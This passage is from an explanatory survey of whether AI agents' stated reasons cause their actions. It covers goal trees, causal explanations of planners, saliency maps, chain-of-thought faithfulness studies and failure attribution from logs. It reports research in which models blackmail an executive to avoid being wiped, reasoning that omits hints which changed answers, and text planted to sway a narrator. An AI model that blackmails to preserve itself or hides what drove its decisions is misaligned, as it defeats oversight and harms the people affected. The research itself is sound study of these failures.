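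Explanations like this are faithful because they come from the same entries the program used to choose the action. They are also easy to test. If an engineer deletes the belief that the agent has its own card and runs the program again, the agent should take the colleague's card. A support agent written this way might have one refund rule for photos and another for managers' approvals, and its log would show which rule produced the refund for the lamp.

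The valuings are less reliable than the other factors because Winikoff's program infers a preference whenever the agent takes one available option over another, rather than looking up a stored one. An agent that chose between available options at random would get the same explanation, and the preference in it would be false.

### False beliefs and unexplained goals

A faithful explanation of this kind can still rest on a mistake. If the coffee agent's information about Ann was out of date, "Ann was not in her office" correctly states the belief that ruled out her coffee, even though she was at her desk. Dennis and colleagues accept the same limit in their method for proving that an agent is safe. A guarantee about the world would have the form $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. They check a weaker statement:

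$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}_{agent}\neg\text{bad}$$

This means the agent never believes that something bad happens. A computer can check this without a model of the outside world, by trying every combination of information the agent might receive. But as Dennis and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, not their effects. An agent with a faulty sensor could pass this check and still cause an accident.

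The tree also doesn't explain how the agent came to hold a belief. In many real systems, a neural network interprets the camera image and passes the result on as a belief. If that network reported damage whenever a customer attached any picture, the support agent's log would still give "the photo shows damage" as the reason for the refund. The log would correctly record the rule the agent applied, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the network was faulty.

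The tree also does not explain why the agent has its goals. The coffee agent tries to get coffee because a programmer put that goal at the top of the tree. Someone who objects to the goal, or to a rule that permits refunds without a human check, needs an explanation from the programmer.

### Short answers and trust

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The median length of the contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors.

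Winikoff then tested both kinds of explanation on people recruited online. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. He received 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the last two. A badly chosen foil may partly explain these mixed results. In one scenario, the contrastive explanation addressed why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip.

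People who saw contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who saw full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none.

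Both kinds of explanation came from the same trees, so the differences in trust were not due to one being more faithful. Winikoff measured people's opinions, including how well they felt they understood the system, but did not test whether they could predict its next action.

### Causes in a calculated decision

The designer of a BDI agent writes down the conditions for each action. Other agents calculate which action has the best prospects. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which specifies the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for getting there. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from it if it always acts as well as possible:

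$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. An agent that follows this equation doesn't store a reason for its action. It may calculate the action from thousands of probabilities and rewards, most of which made no difference to this choice.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding which parts of an agent's calculation caused its action. The method turns the calculation into a causal model, a set of variables joined by equations that show how each affects the next, with the chosen action at the end. An algorithm then changes variables and checks whether the action changes. These variables can be facts about the current state, rewards, probabilities or the values of future states.

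The definition of a cause, which comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, also works when either the photo or the sentence about the manager alone would have been enough for the refund. It allows the algorithm to remove the photo first, confirm that the agent still pays, and then remove the sentence as well. The agent then refuses, so the sentence counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the photo. The algorithm gives each cause a responsibility score, which is higher if more of its alternative values would change the action, and lower if other variables have to change first.

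In the paper's main example, a robot moves around a grid with four goals, each worth a different number of points. It breaks down when a countdown reaches zero, unless it stops at a repair square. In one scenario, the robot has two steps remaining and moves left. The algorithm finds three causes for this move: the countdown (with a score of 0.85), the robot's position (0.68), and its not being on a repair square (0.60). If the robot had headed straight for the second goal, it would have broken down on the way.

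Two other scenarios show why it also matters to ask about rewards. In both, the robot starts on the same square, with the same countdown and the same points for each goal, and moves left. When a repair subtracts one point, the causes of the move are the rewards for goals 1 and 3. When a repair adds two points, the reward for goal 1 is no longer a cause. The robot is now heading for a repair square, where it will repair itself repeatedly to collect points and never reach goal 1. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching that single move, but the causal explanation reveals a mistake in the objective that the designer would want to fix.

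For explanations that cite rewards or probabilities, the method is exact only if the process can be laid out in stages that never loop back, as it can when the number of steps is fixed. Nashed and colleagues offer approximations for other cases. The computation needed to check every combination of variables also grows quickly as variables are added.

In one study, 189 people ranked explanations of a simulated car's behaviour on a highway. They preferred the causal explanations to those from older methods that cited the same kind of information. For example, an older method's explanation for a move to the right was only that the car was in the left lane. The causal version added that the car was two seconds from a collision and that the right lane was empty. The ranking is evidence that the causal explanations are plausible. The argument that they are faithful is based on the equations, which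 reproduce the planner's own calculation.

### Heat maps of game-playing agents

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions more likely if they lead to reward. When the policy is a neural network, the effects of this training are spread across its weights. There is no tree of goals through which to trace an action, and often no explicit table of probabilities. Much of the research on explaining such agents has used old Atari video games, in which the network receives the pixels on the screen and scores each possible move.

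Saliency maps were a popular way to explain these moves. They highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the network's scores. One method blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the scores change, and repeats this across the image. Another masks whole objects, and a third calculates how sensitive the scores are to each pixel.

A saliency map like this shows where the network is sensitive, and people then supply the reason. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall, which lets the ball bounce around behind it, and the maps highlight the tunnel. People may conclude from this that the agent has learned to aim there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about such agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation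 of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write every such claim in one form: a set of objects $X$ is salient, so the agent has learned a representation $R$, which results in behaviour $B$. For Breakout, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly built tunnel, which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball there. If the agent recognises tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere on the screen should also be salient.

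To test this, they used a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state directly. Blurring or masking produces screens that could never occur in play, and a network may respond oddly to them. Moving the wall of bricks, by contrast, produces an ordinary screen with the tunnel in a new place.

All three of the claims they tested failed, each in a different way:

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** The tunnel lit up less when the researchers moved the bricks to the left and more when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels.
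- **The score in Amidar.** In this game, which resembles Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The researchers froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance suffered to different degrees, so the score did affect its play. But the maps hardly changed, and they gave almost no indication of which edits would do the most harm.
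- **The enemies in Amidar.** Enemies close to the player seemed to light up more, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect either.

The last result is especially awkward, because the researchers had seen the pattern themselves while watching the maps, and it wasn't there.

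These tests covered only two games and one training method. In Breakout, the researchers measured how brightly the saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but not where the agent sent the ball. They showed that the map doesn't establish that the agent aims at tunnels, but they didn't rule out that it does. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested in separate experiments.

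### Rationales that sound human

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) took a different approach in *Automated Rationale Generation*, using Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river with floating logs. They had 60 people play the game and explain each move aloud during a ten-second pause, which produced over 2,000 pairs of moves and explanations. They then trained a second neural network, of a type common in machine translation, to turn a game position and a move into an explanation like the players'. For a step forward, it might produce the explanation that the path was clear, so it was safe to move.

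An earlier paper from the project, *Rationalization* (2017), describes the aim as explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". Ehsan and colleagues say that such rationales do not necessarily reveal how the agent decided. They wanted explanations that were quick to produce and that non-experts could follow, and they suggest adding more technical methods where people need them.

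The researchers therefore showed 128 people videos of five moves, each with three rationales, and asked them to rate whether each rationale inspired confidence, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand it. The generated rationales scored much higher than ones picked at random from the players' explanations, but lower than the best human ones. However, human players made the moves in the videos, so the study could not test whether the rationales correctly described an agent's decision.

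A second study, with 65 people, shows how a more popular explanation can be less faithful. One version of the network received only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, and the other received the whole board. When asked which version gave them more confidence in the agent, 48 people chose the whole-board version and 15 chose the other. Many said that it seemed to plan ahead. But Ehsan and colleagues had also found that a reinforcement-learning agent could play the game well with only a limited window. If developers attached the more popular rationales to that agent, it could appear to have moved because of a log outside its window.

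Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too heavily on opinions like these and propose measuring what people can do with an explanation. In their example, a trained agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. After reading an explanation, a participant might have to predict the soldier's next move, or choose which change to the scene would alter that move, such as removing the nearest skeleton. In a Frogger version of the second test, a rationale that cited a log outside the agent's window would do badly, because moving the log would not change the agent's move. Gyevnar and Towers warn that the first test could be too easy, because people may be able to guess the next move without the explanation.

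### A language model as narrator

Developers can now have a language model explain another agent's decisions without first collecting human explanations. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this with an agent whose beliefs are explicit, so that they could compare the explanations with the beliefs. The agent tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. Its belief is a probability distribution over the level, trend and volatility of demand. At each step, a language model receives the old belief, the new reading, the updated belief, a forecast and the action, and writes one sentence explaining why the agent acted. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model.

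In the first test, they added 600 megawatts to ten consecutive demand readings. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. All 30 narrations accurately described the agent's mistaken belief and presented its actions as routine, without flagging anything unusual. A printout from a goal tree would likewise repeat a false belief if the tree contained one.

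It's unclear how much of the failure was due to the narrator models. The agent's ordinary error was already about 403 megawatts. The researchers tried only one size of false reading and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications and "not the math".

In the second test, Raval and colleagues counted an action as wrong if demand then moved in the opposite direction and the agent's own planner rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o and Claude each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19. They described the actions as saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The figures they cited were correct, but the prompt did not include the planner's ratings, which would have shown that the actions were poor.

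These rates of 80% to 95% don't measure how often narrators go wrong in general. The researchers asked why the agent had chosen the action, which presupposes a good reason, and did not record how they selected the 20 cases. With so few cases, the true rate for GPT-4o or Claude could be anywhere from 58% to 92%. In ordinary conditions, GPT-4o scored 66% and Claude 78% on a measure of explanation quality that combines several kinds of rating rather than counting true explanations. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also found that an outsider could influence the narration by planting text in the agent's data.

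They suggest showing the narrator the next-best action and having it compare that action with the chosen one, but they have not tested this. For an agent with explicit beliefs and a planner that rates its options, a simpler safeguard is to print the beliefs and ratings next to the narration, so an operator can see when the narration doesn't match them.

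## Do the reasons a language-model agent writes before acting cause the action?

The narrators that Raval and colleagues tested explained decisions another system had already made. Most current agents also write their own reasons before they act, in text called the chain of thought. Developers want this text mainly because models solve harder problems when they work in steps. In the refund case, it might read: "The customer reports damage. The photo shows a crack in the base. The rules allow a refund for visible damage, so I will issue one."

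The text an agent writes before acting looks like a rationale because it comes just before the action. A language model generates each word from all the preceding words, including its own, so the sentence about the crack is part of the input when the agent calls the refund tool and could well be a cause. But the customer's message is still in the input too. The agent may be responding directly to the claim about the manager, while the sentences in between merely resemble the way people usually justify a refund. Written reasoning may carry out computation that the next action needs, leave notes for later decisions, or describe a decision without causing it (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026, *Computation, Not Memory*), and nobody can tell which just by reading it.

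### Hints missing from the reasoning

In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a known influence to the prompt and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned it. They arranged multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on a new question where it was wrong, and argued for it in detail without mentioning the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, paraphrasing it or inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the reasoning considerably more in some tasks than in others.

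Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and examined only the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer than reasoning that included it, so reasoning that looks thorough can still leave out what changed the answer.

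In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on twelve models with public weights, the newest from early 2026. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average was 53.9% for hints that suggested an answer the user favoured, the closest match to the customer's claim about a manager.

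These percentages are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same cases moved the overall rate by up to 12.9 points. Judging by the number of runs, each model also answered each question only once per condition, so the study doesn't measure how often a model would give the same answer on repeated runs, and some answers may have changed because of an incidental effect of the edit. A keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, a gap too large for either problem to explain. A customer who sees only the agent's final answer would miss most of these mentions.

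Hint experiments can show that a chain of thought omits a cause. They can't show whether the sentences it does contain had any effect.

### Resampling from a chosen sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They restart the model just before the sentence and let it write to the end 100 times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the sentence mattered, the mix of final answers will differ between the two sets of runs.

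Some of the runs that start before $S_i$ will begin with a new sentence $T_i$ that means the same thing, and these reveal nothing about its absence. The researchers therefore keep only the runs in which $T_i$ differs in meaning, judged by a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. With $A_{S_i}$ for the answers when the sentence is present and $A'_{S_i}$ for the answers after resampling, the importance of the sentence is

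$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}[P \,\|\, Q] = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose an agent pays a refund in 90% of runs that contain a certain sentence. If it pays a refund in 13% of runs without the sentence, the divergence is about 1.6. If it pays in 88% of them, the divergence is about 0.002.

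Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and demands an answer, gives calculations the most credit. But a calculation may be bound to follow from an earlier plan. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A model that has decided to count four binary digits for each of the five symbols will almost certainly go on to write 20, so the multiplication adds little. (The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three digits.)

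The method takes a lot of computation. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so 100 runs per sentence comes to more than 14,000 runs for a single chain of thought. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) raises this objection. It also criticises a companion technique from the same paper as the method, which hides a sentence from the rest of the model's processing, for hiding only one sentence at a time. Doing so can miss a cause when another would have been enough by itself.

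### Blackmail, and ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a decision with an alarming stated motive. In the scenario, taken from Anthropic's research on "agentic misalignment", a model plays Alex, an email agent at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from the inbox that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5pm. Some models threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancels the wipe. Their reasoning includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," so self-preservation is the obvious explanation, as it was in the shutdown experiments.

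The researchers used two Qwen models, Nvidia's modified version of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, then ran 100 rollouts from every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or self-preservation.

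The original importance measure gave all these functions roughly equal scores, but it was flawed because deleted ideas came back. The emails about the affair are still in the prompt, so a model that loses one sentence about leverage may write another a few lines later. The run that is supposed to lack the idea then contains it, and the comparison understates the idea's effect.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience. After resampling, their algorithm searches the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, it resamples again from there, and it counts the rounds until the idea stays away. They then recalculate importance using only runs in which nothing similar appears at any later position $j$:

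$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models. Their corrected importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would mean a shift of at most about four percentage points in the blackmail rate if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to reveal the affair, were harder to remove and had larger effects.

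The corrected measure partly builds in the high score for plans, because a run with no remaining plan to blackmail Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation doesn't have this problem, so it is good evidence that sentences about self-preservation were not what led the models to blackmail him.

It is harder to tell whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, because deleting "My primary goal is survival" leaves the news of the wipe in the inbox, and a model could respond to that news without writing about survival. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Thought Branches* concludes that such sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The paper's discussion is more cautious, and says the finding isn't definitive about self-preservation because a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

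### Why handwritten edits understate causes

Lanham and colleagues, like many researchers since, changed the model's reasoning by writing the new text themselves. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy, meaning the model would probably not have produced it at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sample many next sentences from the model and choose one with the meaning they want.

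One experiment tested the effect of inserting sentences at influential points in a model's reasoning, in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, proposed an alternative or otherwise encouraged the model to reconsider. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context barely changed how often the model went on to blackmail or blow the whistle. Sentences the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour entirely.

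Models sometimes ignore sentences that researchers write into their reasoning. In one case, the model had just noted that the wipe needed Kyle's passcode. The researchers added "Actually, I'm not sure about this," and the model went on to discuss his keycard as if the sentence weren't there. In the blackmail scenario, models ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. They changed plan immediately at similar rates, after 64.7% of handwritten insertions and 67.4% of resampled ones, so most of the difference in outcomes must have arisen later, perhaps because the models returned to their old plan.

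Some of the gap may also arise because a sentence sampled in context can express doubt about a particular email or step, while a handwritten one is often generic. Still, a handwritten edit that doesn't change the action is weak evidence that the reasoning had no influence. The same caution applies to *Project Ariadne* (2026), which audits agents by replacing one reasoning step with a generated contradiction and rerunning everything after it. If the final answer stays the same, the original step may have been irrelevant, or the agent may have disregarded the new one because it made no sense.

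### A hint that works through the reasoning

When a hint changes a model's answer but doesn't appear in its reasoning, the model might have settled on the answer immediately and then written an argument to justify it, or the hint might have influenced the argument as the model wrote it. Macar and colleagues devised a transplant test to distinguish between these possibilities.

Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)," which always pointed to a wrong answer. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points over 100 runs. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of that chain, and had the model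 complete the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on.

The model could no longer see the hint, but the more of the old reasoning it received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually rather than jumping after a single sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it goes back to check a step, and together these small effects move the model toward the hinted answer.

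In the refund case, the sentence about the manager could work like this by making the agent a little less likely to write "Wait, the order record shows no approval." The sentences the agent does write could all be true and all contribute to the refund, and the only trace of the claim would be the missing check for approval.

The researchers picked the 40 chains by hand, from one fairly small model, and only from questions where the hint worked. They also report that hints usually fail to change an answer. But they found a similar pattern in a more practical decision, when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose whether to interview a job applicant. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Gender and ethnicity almost never appear in models' reasoning, but the sentences in the reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between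 Black women's and White men's names, averaged over eight résumés. This is weaker evidence than the transplants because it comes from a regression and the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

In the résumé study, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but writing it had almost no effect on the decision because earlier sentences had already settled it. Remarks that the applicant was overqualified had a much stronger influence. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for models that play a board game. Cutting the paragraphs that confirmed the chosen move changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Based on its other cuts, however, the paper concludes that the reasoning as a whole does drive the choice.

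### Reasoning swapped between agents

Most of these experiments concern a single answer or email. Mouseli and Moayedi study an agent that acts repeatedly while its surroundings change. It has to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background program locks or unlocks a file and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the file's current state from its history.

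With reasoning turned off, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning on, 1.4% to 2.3% did, depending on how much earlier reasoning remained in the prompt. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Extra processing time doesn't explain the improvement, since a string of dots as long as the reasoning did not reproduce it. An accurate table of which files were locked didn't reproduce it either.

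In the most direct test, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written for a history that differed in the state of one lock, and inserted it into the agent's prompt. The agent followed the inserted reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history, so the content of the reasoning was influencing the action. These are small models that do the task badly without working through it, so the result may not apply to a decision as simple as the refund.

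The timing of the reasoning also matters. In one test, a note that a file was unlocked stayed in the prompt after a later event had locked the file. Qwen3-8B still tried to move the file in 31 of 75 cases when it acted without fresh reasoning, and in 21 cases when it reasoned again first. Fresh reasoning made both models more responsive to the change. By default, the software around these models deletes the reasoning from earlier turns before the next turn. An engineer who reads a complete log may therefore find a persuasive reason that was no longer in the prompt when the agent acted.

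### The dispute over chain of thought as explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They want its steps to be sound, to affect the conclusion, and to include all the relevant causes. The hint experiments are their main evidence that chains of thought leave out relevant causes. They also cite cases in which a model makes an error and then corrects it without saying so. For example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16 but adds up the perimeter using the correct length of 13, so the 13 did not come from the written step.

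Treating a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its actions can mislead people. By one estimate, 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. An engineer who believes a car's written report of "no obstacles ahead" may spend weeks repairing the wrong component.

Macar and colleagues accept that the text is often incomplete but think it can still be informative. They think a hinted chain of thought is usually a real, biased reasoning process, and that resampling can show which parts of it mattered. They also draw on Emmons and colleagues (2025), who argue that some tasks need more computation than a model can do in one pass through its network, so the model has to write out intermediate steps in order to use them. The file experiment fits this argument well, but adding up a familiar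 perimeter may not, since the model can get the right number without the written step.

The two sides disagree less than the title *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* suggests. Barez and colleagues don't demand that the text match every internal computation, and they recommend keeping it as long as researchers verify it by experiment. To test whether a statement is relevant, they suggest replacing it with its opposite and treating it as irrelevant if the answer stays the same. But the blackmail experiments show that a model can easily ignore off-policy edits like this one, so the answer could stay the same even if the original statement mattered.

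Barez and colleagues have the better case about what someone can learn from the text alone. The transplant test worked because the experimenters had planted the hint and knew what to look for. Someone reading the same chain of thought would have seen an ordinary argument for a wrong answer. Resampling every sentence would have identified the influential steps without revealing that a professor's opinion had led to them. To discover that, someone has to change the input and run the decision again.

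### What poker agents say, believe and do

An agent's stated reasons can also conflict with its other records. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play poker against one another and against simple programs with fixed styles. Before each action, a model wrote a short rationale and filled in a structured record of its reasons. It also kept a profile of each opponent, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness. Other language models then compared the rationale with the action, the profiles and the odds.

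These auditors classed a rationale as rationalised if it contradicted the facts of the game, was implausible, or left out beliefs that mattered. They put 31% of rationales in this class before any shared cards were dealt, and 61% after the first three. A more lenient check, based on fixed rules, found a smaller increase, from 15% to 27%. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

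That claim goes further than the audit supports. A rationale can fit the odds perfectly without affecting the action, and an agent can act on a mistaken claim in its rationale. Individual auditors also agreed only modestly with the fixed rules (rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39), and their judgements became less reliable in the later rounds where they reported the most rationalising.

Wang and colleagues ran a causal test on the opponent profiles. They raised or lowered one trait, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and repeated each condition 50 times per model. An adjustment large enough to move a score from 0.5 to 0.92 changed the action in about 26% of cases, and nearly nine in ten of those changes were in the expected direction. So the stored beliefs had some influence on play. The researchers did not edit the rationales in the same way, so it remains unclear whether the agents'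 stated reasons also influenced play.

### Checking the reasons before acting

If bad reasoning can cause a bad action, an agent could check its reasoning before acting. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, built SAVER, a system that does this. The model writes four candidate lines of reasoning in different styles, and the system selects two that differ in structure. An auditing step searches them for faults such as circular arguments, missing assumptions and conclusions without evidence. The model then rewrites only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats up to ten times before the agent commits to an answer.

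Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it. As in the refund example, this is closer to testing whether the step is justified than whether it caused the action. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. Its reasoning had no detected faults 24.9% of the time with an ordinary chain of thought and 81.4% of the time with SAVER, which audits and repairs the reasoning. The repairs and the scoring used the same auditing method, which favours SAVER.

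The effect on answers was much smaller. SAVER matched the correct answer exactly on 43.7% of the questions, compared with 38.3% for ordinary chain of thought, but it scored 44.0% without the repair step. A second set of questions showed the same pattern. The repairs made the reasoning look much better but barely changed accuracy, which suggests that many of the faulty steps had not determined the answers.

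In the refund case, an auditor like this would flag "a manager has approved this" as unsupported, because the order record contains no approval. That could help, since an agent that had relied on the claim might then stop. But the agent might instead replace the sentence with one about the crack in the photo and issue the refund anyway. The log would then contain a reason that satisfies the shop's rules, but no longer the sentence that had prompted the refund.

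## Can the decision be rerun with one thing changed?

An engineer whose agent has failed usually starts with the log, because it already exists. Reading it is slow, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In failure attribution, a model receives the transcript of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error made the system fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model's choice matches the reference answer. When several agents work together, researchers also measure agent accuracy, the share of runs in which the model names the right agent, which is easier than naming the exact step.

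### How well models read logs

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best step accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025, at only about 14%. Newer systems score higher on various sets of runs. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the log by following dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% on hand-crafted ones, against 38.8% and 18.9% for the best model working alone. The best method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) named the right agent 72.3% of the time but the right step only 50.0% of the time. *BLADE* (2026) averaged 57.6% across five sets of runs, against 52.0% for a model that read the whole log at once. The sets differ, so these figures don't show a steady improvement, and even BLADE, which has the highest step accuracy of these systems, named the wrong step in about four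 runs out of ten.

A method may also score well while hardly reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared methods that read the log with a rule that always names the last step. On runs in which agents often failed by leaving something out, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time and beat every trained method tested. GPT-4o did worse than the rule because it tended to pick an early root cause, while the official answer was the late point at which the agent gave up. The official answers aren't obviously better than GPT-4o's. The rule doesn't help on other benchmarks, where the official step comes early or in the middle.

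Models can read logs well when the question is narrower. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault into each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs equally often, because its input was the same with and without the fault. Given the full log and told to check each step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

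A log can reliably show that an agent skipped a check, at least in a simple setting like this one. An auditor can use this record to determine whether the refund was justified, but not what led the agent to skip the check.

### Causes and things that accompany them

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, looked for the sources of failure in the logs of an agent that attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. They had GPT-5 mark where the agent violated any of six rubrics, such as choosing suitable tools, without telling it which runs had succeeded. GPT-5 judged that the agent lost track of the state of its task, for instance by relying on an outdated fact, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with such a lapse and 73.5% of runs without one.

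These percentages come from small samples (10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones), and the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. On a second benchmark, AssistantBench, only 2 of 33 runs succeeded, which is too few for a comparison. Incorrect tool calls were also more common in successful airline runs than in failed ones (45% against 32%), but this does not show that they help.

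Chaduvula and colleagues write in their abstract that state-tracking errors reduce the probability of success by 49%, but they acknowledge in their limitations that the method mainly supports correlational conclusions. A complicated booking could make an agent lose track and also make it fail for some other reason, in which case preventing the lapse would not prevent the failure.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that this problem affects every label given to a finished transcript. Something that causes failure and something that merely accompanies it can both appear in every failed run, and reading more carefully will not tell them apart.

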